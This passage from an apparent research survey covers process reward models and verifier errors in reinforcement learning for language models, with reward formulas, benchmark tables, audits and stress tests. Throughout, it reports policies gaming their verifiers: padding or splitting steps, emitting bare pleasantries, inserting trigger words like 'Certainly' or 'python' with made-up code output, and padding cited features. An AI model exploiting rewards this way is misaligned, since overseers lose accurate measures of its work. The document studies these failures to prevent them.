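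They also examined two simpler remedies, dividing the total by the number of steps and charging a fixed penalty per step. Both could still score artificially padded solutions higher than the unpadded ones. Dividing by the number of steps gives an average, which a policy can raise by repeating a high-scoring line. If A repeated "The answer is 14" ten times, with each repeat scoring 0.95, its average would rise from 0.87 to 0.93.

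### What Delta does to each step

The sign of the Delta reward looks backwards, because a step earns more when the next one scores worse. It makes sense once the policy gradient adds up the rewards from step k to the end. All the later scores cancel, and each step before the last has the return

α r(k) + outcome reward

where α is the weight of the step scores. Each step therefore gets credit for its own score and the final result. A hundred remarks after step 3 add nothing to the return of step 3.

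This update does not maximise the total in the first table. That total contains only the first step's score, so an update that followed it exactly would not use the verifier's scores after step 1. With Delta, later scores still affect the update because −r(k) is part of the reward for step k − 1, which the return of step k does not include.

The last step's return is the outcome reward alone, which gives the policy a small incentive to delay finishing. Suppose it has found that x is 14. If it states the answer now, that step's return is the outcome reward. If it first writes "Let's review our work", which scores 0.95, the return for that step is the outcome reward plus 0.95α. Clipping the scores beforehand removes this incentive because no clipped score is above zero. The Delta runs stayed stable without clipping, so the effect was probably weak when the reward for a correct answer was 5.

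### Training on the worst step

Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum in a method called PURE. Every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one has that step's score as its return, and every later step has a return of 0. In solution A the returns are 0.8, 0.8 and 0. The earlier steps get the lowest score because they helped lead the policy to that step, and the later steps get 0 because they could not have changed the minimum.

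Standard training code adds up rewards, so PURE rescales the scores in a way that makes their sum approximate the minimum:

r\*(k) = r(k) × exp(−r(k)/T) / Σⱼ exp(−r(j)/T)

The fraction is a weight that grows as the score falls, and the weights add up to 1. At a temperature T close to zero, the worst step has nearly all the weight. At the paper's setting of 0.1, the step scored 0.8 has 58% of the weight in solution A, and the weighted total is 0.84 instead of 0.8.

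A nine-step solution from the paper shows why rewarding the sum of step scores taught models to think without solving. The problem was to rotate a complex number. The first three steps planned the work, and the other six carried it out with some mistakes. This verifier gives wrong steps negative scores, so the mistakes lowered the sum.

| Steps | Scores | Returns with the sum | Returns with the minimum form |
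|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3, planning | 0.97, 0.75, 0.99 | 2.54, 1.57, 0.82 | −0.14, −0.19, −0.23 |
| 4–9, solving | 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22, −0.32 | −0.17 to −1.24 | −0.05 to −0.32 |

Without a baseline, the sum form makes planning more likely and all six solving steps less likely, including the two that scored well. After many such updates, the policy plans and then stops. The minimum form makes every step less likely, as an outcome check would, and has its largest effect at step 5, the first mistake. The example uses a temperature of 1, so the returns only approximate the minimum.

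The runs that summed the step scores collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, their average score on five mathematics benchmarks was around 30, compared with 39.5 for the untrained model. Adding outcome rewards on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse. Using the minimum instead of the sum avoided this early collapse and led to the faster learning described earlier.

The next table gives average accuracy on the five benchmarks. The outcome-only runs used known answers for all of the roughly 8,000 problems, and the mixed runs used them for about 800.

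| Model | Before training | Outcome only | Verifier only | Verifier and 10% outcome rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

The paper gives an average of 49.3 for the verifier-only run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the run's five scores average 48.3, the same as for outcome rewards. The mixed run averages 53.3, which is 5.0 points above outcome-only training, but 4.5 of those points come from AMC 2023, a set of 40 competition problems, of which the mixed run solved 33 and the outcome-only run 24. On the other four benchmarks, the mixed run averages 46.0 and the outcome-only run 45.3. The mixture also beat outcome-only training on the two other models, by 3.8 and 2.7 points, so some advantage seems likely. The scores come from each run's best checkpoint, so they don't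 show any later decline.

### Three ways to exploit the scores, and a sudden collapse

Planning without solving was one of three kinds of reward hacking that Cheng and colleagues observed.

The baseline caused another problem. The first version subtracted the average step reward of the other solutions at every step, so solutions with more steps had it subtracted more times. If that average is 0.1, a three-step solution loses 0.3 and an eight-step solution loses 0.8, even if both have the same minimum step reward. The verifier treated a blank line as the boundary between steps, so the policy learned to reduce the penalty by leaving out blank lines and putting its whole solution into one step. The problem went away with a baseline that doesn't depend on the number of steps.

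The most common failure in verifier-only runs resembles solution C. The policy wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The verifier scores each step from only the text up to that point, so a harmless opening can score well even if nothing follows. The minimum form cannot prevent this, because a solution with one harmless step has no worse step to lower its score. In one run, the failure appeared at training step 270, when the verifier's reward rose and the share of correct answers fell sharply. The paper calls this failure inevitable for verifiers of this design. In the main experiment, outcome rewards on 10% of the problems were enough to prevent it.

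Outcome rewards did not prevent every collapse. In a run on Qwen2.5-7B with doubled step rewards, accuracy and reward dropped abruptly at step 365. Incorrect solutions had been long and repetitive for some time without visible harm. Repetitive solutions with correct final answers first appeared at step 361, and the answer check rewarded them. The paper attributes the collapse to these false positives.

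The timing supports that explanation, but in a follow-up test, training still collapsed when the team set the outcome reward for such solutions to 0. They found that the policy had begun to repeat itself in near-synonyms, which their measure of repetition did not detect. That would explain why the change didn't prevent the collapse, but the repetitive solutions could also have been an early symptom of instability with another cause.

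### Step rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Clip, Delta and the minimum form all change what the policy is trying to maximise. Potential-based shaping avoids this. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, considered a function Φ, the potential, that assigns a number to every state. When a step leads from state s to state s′, the policy earns an additional reward

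F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor of the task. Their theorem is that this addition leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever the potential. They also proved a converse. For any other additional reward that depends only on the state, the action and the next state, there is some task with the same states and actions in which the addition makes the wrong policies optimal.

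The guarantee holds only if the potential is a fixed function of the state, the shaping uses the same discount factor as the task, and the shaping reward is added at every step, including the last. In tasks that end, the potential of the final state must also be zero.

A process verifier can supply the potential. Suppose it gives the fraction problem a score of 0.5 before any steps, and γ is 1. The three steps of solution A then earn +0.4, −0.1 and −0.8, where the last is large because the potential at the end is zero. The step rewards in A, B and C each add up to −0.5, since the intermediate scores cancel and only the starting score remains. With the outcome reward added, A gets 0.5, and B and C each get −0.5.

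Without the deduction at the end, the guarantee no longer holds. The total becomes the last score minus 0.5, which is 0.4 for A and B and 0.45 for C, so training favors ending on a remark that the verifier scores highly.

The theorem does not cover how fast the policy learns. If GRPO uses only each solution's total reward, shaping has no effect, because it adds the same −0.5 to every solution in the group. In methods that give each step its own return, the shaping rewards from state s to the end add up to −Φ(s). This sum does not depend on the step the policy takes in s, so it acts as a baseline, changing the noise in the updates but not their average. Using an accurate estimate of the chance of success as the potential reduces the noise, but a poor potential can increase it. In solution B, every step after the first has a return of −0.9 instead of 0. If the verifier scores those states too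 high, this adds large terms to the updates that cancel only over many samples.

The guarantee also concerns the optimal policy, which a small model may never reach in a limited number of updates. Training with shaping can therefore stop at a different policy than training without it, even if both would eventually reach the same one.

Delta resembles shaping, but it adds the score after a step, which depends on the step's content, whereas shaping subtracts the score before the step. Delta can therefore provide a training signal that the outcome doesn't, but it loses shaping's guarantee. Setlur and colleagues' progress under a prover involves a similar tradeoff, because it credits each step with its own change in score without adding the changes that follow.

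### Rewarding the steps before the first mistake

Shaping can't help when every attempt in a group fails, because the totals stay equal. Three methods from 2026 use step scores to tell failed attempts apart and the outcome check to limit the scores' influence.

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the verifier only to find the first mistake in a solution with a wrong answer. A correct solution gets a reward of 1. In a wrong one, the text before the first mistake gets 0.5 and the rest gets 0. The method, VPPO, then subtracts the group's average reward, weighted by length within each solution, but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

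The four-step solution at the beginning of this article went wrong at step 3. If its steps are equally long, and a group contains three solutions like it and one correct solution, each wrong solution averages 0.25 and the group's mean is (1 + 3 × 0.25)/4 = 0.44. The correct solution then gets an advantage of +0.56, the two sound steps in each wrong solution get +0.06, and the steps from the mistake onward get −0.44. If all four solutions failed this way, ordinary GRPO would give every step an advantage of zero, whereas VPPO would give +0.25 to the sound steps and −0.25 to the others.

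When most attempts in the group are correct, the mean rises above 0.5 and the sound steps of a failed attempt get a negative advantage. Liu and colleagues found that replacing such negative values with zero worked better for a model that had already learned to follow instructions.

VPPO uses Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as its verifier and treats the first step that scores below 0.8 as the first mistake. The team chose this threshold on ProcessBench, using 1,700 solutions with wrong answers. The verifier located the first mistake correctly in 63% of them, placed it too early in 25%, placed it too late in 7% and found no mistake in 4.5%. Only placing the mistake too late rewards a wrong step. Placing it too early just withholds some credit, and when the verifier finds no mistake, VPPO gives the whole solution 0, so solutions B and C would both earn nothing.

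A policy can still exploit this rule. The prompt told the model to number its steps, and when the whole sound prefix earned a reward, the policy divided its reasoning into many tiny steps, which put more of its text before the step containing the mistake. Withholding the reward from the end of the prefix, over a length equal to that of the problem statement, greatly reduced the number of steps. This cut-off is a rule of thumb and, according to the paper, probably won't suit every task.

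The table gives average accuracy over eight mathematics benchmarks. Zou and colleagues' mixed reward is 0.8 times the average step score plus 0.2 times the outcome.

| Model | Before training | Outcome only | Mixed reward | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 20.2 | 33.7 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.8 | 36.6 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.1 | 42.9 | 39.8 | 44.8 |

VPPO scored 1.4 to 1.9 points higher than outcome-only training and took about 1.1 times as long per training step. More than two-thirds of the gain on the 8-billion-parameter model came from one competition, where accuracy rose from 5.4% to 12.9%. The mixed reward did worse than the outcome reward alone on all three models. Its step scores are bounded, but they can add up to 0.8 to the reward, four times the 0.2 added for a correct answer. A wrong solution with an average step score of 0.9 therefore earns 0.72,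 while a correct solution with an average of 0.6 earns 0.68.

Part of the evidence for preserving sound prefixes comes from a test on 30 problems from AIME 2025. On eight of them, the model failed in all 32 attempts but solved the problem at least once when it continued from the sound part of a failed attempt. However, the model made 32 new attempts from each prefix, so it could have had up to 1,024 attempts at a problem. Some of the eight successes may be due to the extra attempts.

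### Comparing wrong solutions only with each other

A second method, PROGRS, keeps the outcome advantage and adds a smaller bonus from the step scores. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compute the advantage of solution i as

Aᵢ = outcome advantage + λ S̃ᵢ

Here λ sets the strength of the bonus. For a correct solution, S̃ᵢ is its overall process score S. For a wrong one, it is S minus the average score of the wrong solutions in the group. Wrong solutions that score above this average therefore gain reward, those below it lose reward, and the gains and losses cancel out.

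The overall score S is an average over groups of three neighbouring steps, with a deduction where the scores within a group vary. The deduction lowers solution A from 0.87 to 0.81 and leaves B at 0.90, since B's scores are all the same. With λ set to 1 for illustration, the three solutions get these advantages:

| Solution | Outcome alone | Scores added without centring | PROGRS |
|---|---|---|---|
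| A (correct) | +1.41 | +2.23 | +2.23 |
| B (wrong) | −0.71 | +0.19 | −0.73 |
| C (wrong) | −0.71 | +0.24 | −0.68 |

Without centring, the update makes both wrong solutions more likely. With centring, C is still slightly above B, but both are well below zero.

Rezaei Ravari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the hardest MATH problems. They used the version of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B that Park and colleagues had corrected with quantile regression as their verifier. They did not compare it with the uncorrected version. The outcome-only baseline was DAPO, a variant of GRPO that sets different limits on raising and lowering a solution's probability. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs. Training used eight solutions per problem unless the row gives a different number.

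| Training | MATH500 | AMC 2023 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 68.4 | 48.8 | 14.6 | 31.3 |
| Outcome only, 16 solutions | 69.7 | 52.0 | 18.8 | 32.0 |
| PROGRS | 74.9 | 59.0 | 22.1 | 35.1 |
| PROGRS without centring | 67.8 | 54.0 | 20.2 | 30.8 |
| PROGRS without the deduction for variation | 71.8 | 50.5 | 20.2 | 33.5 |

PROGRS's gains over outcome-only training are larger than VPPO's, but on MATH500 they disappear without centring. Results on two AIME competitions were too noisy to separate the methods. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, PROGRS scored highest on MATH500 (81.5%), but one outcome-only run scored higher on AMC 2023, 66.0% to 57.0%. The comparison matches budgets by number of solutions and leaves out most of the compute needed to run a 7-billion-parameter verifier on every step.

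The paper describes centring as a way to reduce noise without changing the average update. That would be true if the method subtracted the average from all solutions, as an ordinary baseline does. Over wrong solutions alone, the average of ∇ log π adds up to ∇P(wrong), the direction that makes wrong answers more likely. Subtracting an average score μ from them therefore adds

−λμ ∇P(wrong) = λμ ∇P(correct)

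to the average update, if μ is held constant. Centring has the same effect as a larger reward for correct answers, by λ times about 0.56 in the reported training data. This may explain part of its success. In a separate comparison with four solutions per problem, centring on the average of the whole group, which adds no such push, reached only 63.8% on MATH500, against 74.1% for PROGRS. A run with a larger outcome reward and no step scores would show how much the verifier itself contributed.

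### Using the scores only when every attempt fails

*VeriGate* has the strictest rule, using step scores only when every solution in a group is wrong. It then adds up the step scores from each step to the end of the solution, subtracts the mean of these sums over all steps in the group, and divides by their standard deviation. If the group contains both correct and wrong solutions, it trains on the outcome alone. If every solution is correct, it does not use the verifier in the update.

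All-wrong groups are common on hard problems. A policy that succeeds 5% of the time fails all eight attempts with probability 0.95⁸ = 0.66. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct produced all-wrong groups on 45.6% of MATH problems before training and 39.9% after one epoch. On DAPO-MATH, a harder collection, the figures were 82.9% and 78.2%. The step scores can therefore drive much of the training even under this rule.

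The three methods differ most on a group that contains only B and C:

| Method | Advantage of B | Advantage of C |
|---|---|---|
| VPPO | 0 | 0 |
| PROGRS, with λ = 1 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| VeriGate | +1.61 at the first step, falling to −1.29 at the last | −1.27 |

Under VeriGate, B's opening steps get a large positive advantage because seven more steps follow, each scored 0.9. The paper proves that VeriGate's advantages stay the same if every cumulative sum in a group rises by the same amount. But the proof doesn't cover a verifier that scores every step 0.2 too high, because in an eight-step solution that error raises the first step's cumulative sum by 1.6 and the last step's by only 0.2. The incentive to write more steps returns on problems where no correct solution is present to offset it.

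*VeriGate* nevertheless reports less reward hacking than training on a combined verifier score, and average accuracy gains of about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Its restriction to all-wrong groups may keep the length incentive small, particularly if the policy soon solves some of those problems and the outcome check takes over. The method does not limit this incentive on problems that the policy never solves.

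## Testing a verifier before training on it

Solutions A, B and C exposed faults in several reward formulas without any training. A designer can turn that kind of check into a routine:

1. Collect several solutions to each of a few dozen problems, in a known order of quality. Some should come from the policy. The designer writes the rest to tempt the verifier, for example by padding a correct solution with empty lines, cutting one short or replacing one with a harmless remark.
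2. Score them with the full reward that training will use, including the formula that combines the step scores. Measure how often the reward prefers the worse of two solutions, and whether it is too high or too low on average.
3. Train for a few dozen steps as a pilot. Count the groups in which every solution gets the same reward, and check a sample of solutions by some means other than the verifier.
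4. Decide whether to go ahead, change the reward or drop the verifier.

The main measurement in step 2 is the selection error, the probability that the worse of two solutions of different true quality gets the higher reward. A tie in reward counts as one half. A perfect ranking has a selection error of 0, and a random ranking has 0.5. Both solutions in a pair should answer the same problem, because GRPO only compares solutions to the same problem. The other measurement is the average of reward minus true quality, which is positive if the verifier scores solutions too high on average and negative if it scores them too low.

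### A task with an exact true reward

In most tasks, people or a stronger model have to judge the true quality of an output, and they make mistakes too. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a task where a program can compute the quality of an explanation exactly.

The task is to explain access decisions. A list of rules, called a gate, allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role, the authentication level and whether the message contains credentials. The policy receives the request, the rules and the decision, and writes two to four sentences explaining the decision. Another program extracts the features that the explanation cites.

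The ten features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can check them all. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values settles the decision, whatever values the other features take. It is a minimal reason if it would stop being sufficient without any one of its members. The true reward combines two quantities:

- Precision P is the share of the cited features that belong to some minimal reason.
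- Recall R is the largest share of any one minimal reason that the explanation cites.

The reward is the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, with deductions for excessive length and for naming the wrong decision. One explanation in the study cited eight features, of which only three mattered. Its precision was 3/8, and its recall was 1 because it cited every feature that mattered, so it earned 2 × 0.375/1.375 = 0.55.

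This reward scores the stated reasons as well as the decision, as a process verifier should. But it gives each short explanation only one total score, so the study can't test the length incentives from adding up step scores.

### Seven ways to get the reward wrong

Arunkumar and colleagues built seven imperfect verifiers, each with one part of the exact reward altered.

- Outcome-only checks whether the explanation names the right decision.
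- Sufficiency measures how far the cited features settle the decision, with no penalty for citing extra ones.
- Recall-only uses R and ignores P.
- Extraction noise randomly changes whether each feature counts as cited, with a probability of 5%, 15% or 30%.
- Coarse categories treat related features, such as different kinds of sensitive content, as the same.
- Outdated rules compute the reasons from a gate with one rule missing.
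- The model judge uses Claude Haiku, a small language model, to extract the cited features.

The table shows the audit applied to four explanations of one decision that depends on exactly two features. The sufficiency scores of 0.7 and 0.5 are invented, and the other values follow from the definitions.

| Explanation | True reward | Sufficiency | Recall-only | Outcome-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
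| Faithful: cites the two features | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Partial: cites one of them | 0.67 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Padded: cites all ten features | 0.33 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Bare: gives only the decision | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Selection error | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Average error | 0 | +0.30 | +0.13 | +0.50 |

The four explanations form six pairs. Sufficiency gives the faithful and padded explanations the same score, which counts as half an error, and scores the padded explanation higher than the partial one, which counts as a full error. Its selection error is therefore 1.5/6 = 0.25.

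This result depends on the padded explanation being in the set, because the audit can find only the weaknesses that its examples cover. Without it, sufficiency and recall-only both rank the remaining three correctly, so their selection errors fall to zero. The average error of recall-only also changes from +0.13 to −0.06, which would make it look pessimistic.

### Training on the imperfect rewards

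The policy was Qwen3-4B. After fine-tuning on example explanations, it scored 0.731 on 96 requests from gates kept out of training. The team then trained a separate copy on each verifier's reward for 150 steps, sampling eight explanations per step and comparing them as GRPO does. They also scored every explanation with the exact reward but didn't use those scores in the updates.

The next table shows the audit alongside the results. Two values separated by a slash come from two runs with different random seeds. A step has no signal when all eight explanations get the same reward.

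| Training reward | Selection error | Average error | Steps without signal | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 11 / 24 | 0.838 / 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 68 / 51 | 0.667 / 0.639 |
| Recall-only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 75 | 0.692 |
| Outcome-only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 137 | 0.714 |
| Noise, 5% | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0 | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0 | 0.678 / 0.648 |
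| Noise, 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0 | 0.641 |
| Outdated rules | 0.066 | −0.083 | 16 / 4 | 0.875 / 0.840 |
| Coarse categories | 0.036 | +0.020 | 9 / 12 | 0.844 / 0.806 |
| Model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 26 | 0.865 |

In the first sufficiency run, the verifier's score on the held-out requests ended at 0.940, while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy had learned to pad its citations with unneeded features. The average number cited rose during training from 6.0 to 7.5 in this run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second, while both exact-reward runs ended below 4. Recall-only uses a different formula but also doesn't penalize padding, and it produced the same behaviour, with a verifier score of 0.974 and a true reward of 0.692.

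The outcome-only reward provided no signal on 137 of the 150 steps because nearly every explanation had the right decision. The final score of 0.714 is within sampling error of the starting score.

Extraction noise did more than slow the policy's learning. At 15%, it changes the set of cited features in about 80% of explanations (1 − 0.85¹⁰). A policy that only learned more slowly should still have finished at or above 0.731, but the runs with 15% and 30% noise finished below it. The optimiser also mattered. In an earlier version of the training method, with smaller groups, a higher learning rate and no limit on gradient size, a run with 15% noise fell to 0.083. One run on the exact reward fell to 0.401 with those settings, so the verifier did not cause all of the collapse.

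Outdated rules, coarse categories and the model judge did little or no harm. With outdated rules, the two runs ended with training rewards of 0.619 and 0.458, far below the true quality of the explanations. But the ranking was nearly right, and both policies improved about as much as those trained on the exact reward, as the algebra of group normalisation predicts. The second coarse-category run scored 0.065 below the exact-reward average, slightly more than the team's 0.05 limit for a harmless error.

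The team had informally expected the policy to exploit the model judge, which at the start of training scored the policy's explanations at 0.884 when their true reward was 0.731. The selection error of 0.090 was a better guide to the result. However, the judge's scores were too low on average for the audit's examples and too high for the policy's explanations, so the direction of a verifier's average error can depend on which texts it scores.

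### Predicting the damage

Arunkumar and colleagues define damage as the average final true reward of the exact-reward runs, 0.871, minus the final true reward of the run in question. They fitted the formula

damage ≈ β × s × u

where s is the selection error and u is the share of training steps with a signal, which a pilot can estimate. The fitted β is 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, s is 0.209 and u is 82/150 = 0.547, so the predicted damage is 0.207. The actual damage was 0.204.

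This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula did not predict any of the 13 runs in advance. The team fitted the formula to those runs after they had finished, and audited the training gates only afterward too.

A more basic problem is that the formula predicts zero damage for a run with no signal at any step, because u would be zero. The policy in such a run would stay at 0.731, and by the team's definition its damage would be 0.140, because it would miss the improvement that the exact reward provides. This probably explains why the formula predicts 0.071 for the outcome-only run, less than half of the actual 0.158.

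The different values of β do not show that optimism itself is harmful. Subtracting 0.5 from every sufficiency score would make that verifier pessimistic but leave the GRPO advantages, and therefore training, unchanged. Yet the formula would predict less than half the damage. Both verifiers in the study that reward padding are optimistic, whereas all the harmful pessimistic ones add random noise. The two values of β may therefore reflect whether the policy can exploit the error. The paper advises designers to prefer a pessimistic verifier if they have to choose, but when rewards go through group normalisation, it makes more sense to look for exploitable errors in the ranking.

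### A second implementation

The team repeated the experiments with different training software, two models of about 4 billion parameters (Qwen3-4B and Phi-3.5-mini) and several technical variations. The sufficiency verifier did damage in all ten new comparisons, by more than two standard errors in seven of them, and the policy trained on it again cited more features than the one trained on the exact reward. The recall-only verifier did more damage, at 0.122. Verifiers with coarse categories or outdated rules remained nearly harmless.

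The size of the damage did not replicate. The new sufficiency runs lost between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. The original formula predicted a loss of 0.311 for the first of these runs, which lost 0.084, and 0.389 for the outcome-only run, which lost 0.033. Refitting the formula gave β values of 0.565 and 0.175, a ratio of 3.2, but the ratio's 95% interval runs from 1.0 to 10.5.

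Arunkumar and colleagues tested whether the number of trained parameters, the numerical precision or the amount of training explained the smaller damage, and none of them did. Damage is the gap between the exact-reward policy and the sufficiency policy, so it also shrinks when the exact-reward policy does worse. In one closely matched comparison, the exact-reward policy reached 0.797 instead of 0.871, and the sufficiency policy reached 0.714 instead of 0.653. The weaker exact-reward run accounts for 0.074 of the 0.135 difference in damage. It is unclear why the policy learned less from the exact reward.

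The starting policy also mattered. Sufficiency did not clearly harm a weakly prepared Phi model, but it lowered performance by 0.087 when the model had been fine-tuned for longer beforehand. A pilot on a weaker model than the one the designer intends to train could therefore miss an exploitable error.

A test on 14 public access policies gave similar audit results, with selection errors of 0.488 for outcome-only and 0.165 for sufficiency. Training on these policies showed little, because the model already scored 0.759 at the start and even the exact reward gave no signal in 85 of 150 steps. The team also tested its earlier models on five of the policies, and the one that had learned to pad got the highest F1 score, 0.779, compared with 0.740 and 0.745 for the models trained on the exact reward. These differences are within the margin of error, but someone who wants to know why a request was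 blocked learns little from a list of nearly every feature, so an exactly computed reward can still have target mismatch.

The evidence for the audit comes from one family of tasks, using models of about 4 billion parameters. An 8-billion-parameter model did not fit on the team's hardware. In the original experiment, the outcome-only, recall-only, judge, 5% noise and 30% noise results each come from a single run. The study supports using selection error to compare rewards, but not to predict how much accuracy a run will lose.

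### How much error can training tolerate?

Other researchers have added errors to outcome checks and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each, and evaluated it on 90 others. Each time a problem came up, they made a new random draw and, with probability p, swapped passes and failures on every test for the whole group of programs.

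The policy trained without noise scored 0.890, averaged over two late evaluations. Compared with that score, the loss was below 1 percentage point at every noise rate tested up to 20%, although the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The loss was about 2 points at 30% noise, and performance dropped substantially at 40%. Gupta and Joshi cite these results as evidence that training tolerates 15% noise, but Plesner and colleagues, who reported them, warn that they do not establish a threshold.

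Reversing a whole group's results reverses every advantage in it. If this happens with probability p, an advantage whose correct value is A averages (1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A. At 20% noise, that is 60% of the correct value and still has the right sign. Errors that affect individual programs do more harm because they change the comparisons within the group. The best score was 0.900 without noise. At a noise rate of 10%, it was 0.891 when the noise reversed whole groups, 0.864 when it reversed all the results of individual programs and 0.854 when it reversed single test results. The same error rate can therefore have different effects, although the last two scores come from only two runs each.

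Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language-model judges that predicted the test results. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy reached a best score of 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined to 0.652 while the judge's reward rose. Each result comes from one run. All the noise experiments kept an accurate penalty for answers without a code block, so some of the improvement from the starting score of 0.487 came from learning the format.

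Egashira and colleagues found a much worse outcome when the checker's errors depended on what the policy wrote. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add several decimal numbers. With a correct checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. Moderate random errors delayed training. A checker that rejected correct answers written in English also delayed it, and Qwen learned to answer in Chinese.

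False positives tied to a word had more lasting effects. In one experiment, the checker accepted any solution containing "Certainly", and in another, any solution containing "python". Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% after training with a correct checker. With "Certainly", the policy added the word to mostly sound arithmetic and stopped improving because nearly every solution was rewarded. With "python", it wrote imitation code and then made up the output.

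Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by the conditional advantage of a trigger t, which is the average true advantage of the solutions that contain it:

C(t) = (1/|Sₜ|) Σ A\*(y), summed over the solutions y in Sₜ

Sₜ is the set of solutions containing the trigger, and A\* is the advantage that a correct checker would give. In the earlier group of four with one correct solution, a trigger found only in two wrong solutions has a conditional advantage of −0.58. If the trigger appears in the correct solution and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (1.73 − 0.58)/2 = +0.58. Among the common triggers, those that caused collapse had negative conditional advantages, and those with positive ones usually stopped the improvement early.

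A lower initial error rate did not guarantee a better result. In another experiment, the checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the true one. Accepting errors in only one direction halved the range of wrong answers that passed, but made the final policy worse, probably because the policy learned to overestimate or underestimate every sum.

The evidence also conflicts on whether random false positives or random false negatives do more damage. Arunkumar and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Mitsuhashi and colleagues, who added both kinds of error to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and found false negatives more damaging. Rad and colleagues had found the opposite in programming. Problem difficulty may explain the difference, because false negatives weaken the signal more on easy problems and false positives weaken it more on hard ones. Grade-school problems are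 easy for many current models.

### Does random against systematic error settle the dispute?

Gupta and Joshi argue that most of the contradictions disappear once researchers separate random errors from errors that the policy can learn to trigger. This distinction fits the two main cases well. The policy could not make Plesner and colleagues' noise more favourable by writing its programs differently, whereas in the other case it could earn a reward on every sum by writing "python". But a systematic error is not always exploitable. The weak unit tests described earlier accepted particular wrong programs, but those mistakes did not spread during training.

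The distinction is less useful for predicting the size of a loss. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards reversed on 40% of problems, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, although J was 0.4, where the theory predicts slower learning rather than collapse. Random noise in the access task also left policies below their starting point.

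Errors that the policy can't exploit can also harm training. When researchers replaced 10% of the reference answers with a model's own wrong answers, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points. Replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8 points. A larger training budget would not correct a wrong reference answer.

Most of this evidence comes from one family of models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. In one study, training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, so some of these models may appear to tolerate bad verifiers because they improve with almost any reward. GLM4 9B, from a different family, also tolerated 10% noise in Plesner and colleagues' experiment, but that noise reversed the results of whole groups, the mildest kind they tested.

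The cause of a verifier's errors is more informative to a designer than their rate, but knowing the cause doesn't replace measurement. The designer should measure random errors on individual solutions in a pilot with the actual policy, but should search deliberately for exploitable errors, because an ordinary sample may contain too few examples to reveal them.

### Searching for exploitable errors

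In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) automate this search. They start with a correct solution, edit it so that its final answer becomes wrong, and check whether the verifier's overall score rises. Each time it does, they have found a pair of solutions that the verifier ranks in the wrong order.

The edits come in five kinds, including false verification steps, confident but unsupported conclusions and repetition of the wrong answer. Each kind has five sizes, which gives a grid of 25 cells. The search method, MAP-Elites, keeps the most successful edit found in each cell and modifies it to look for better ones. The edits it keeps show several kinds of weakness, whereas a search for the single best attack may return many versions of the same attack.

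The main test used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and solutions to grade-school math problems. When the overall score was the mean of the step scores, the search found 44 successful edits, which raised the score by up to 0.294. When the overall score was the minimum, the search found one. Most of the edits that succeeded under the mean added plausible checks after a wrong answer. Empty padding worked just as well, so the added lines did not need to support the answer.

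The reason is simple arithmetic. If a solution has k steps with mean score r̄, adding m steps with mean score ū changes the overall mean by

m/(k + m) × (ū − r̄)

Repeating the last line of solution A raised its average score in the same way. Adding steps cannot raise the minimum score, because the lowest-scoring step is still there.

The number of successful edits can be misleading without their size. On MATH-500, the search found 41 successes with the mean and 19 with the minimum, but the largest increases were 0.232 and 0.020, respectively. For another verifier, from the RLHFlow project, the search found hundreds of successes, but none raised the score by more than 0.005. Even increases this small can matter under GRPO, which turns near-ties into full-size updates.

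Testing every combination in the grid found successful edits in 48% of the cells, compared with 40% for MAP-Elites with the same number of trials. A designer with a small set of possible edits can therefore try them all instead of using MAP-Elites.

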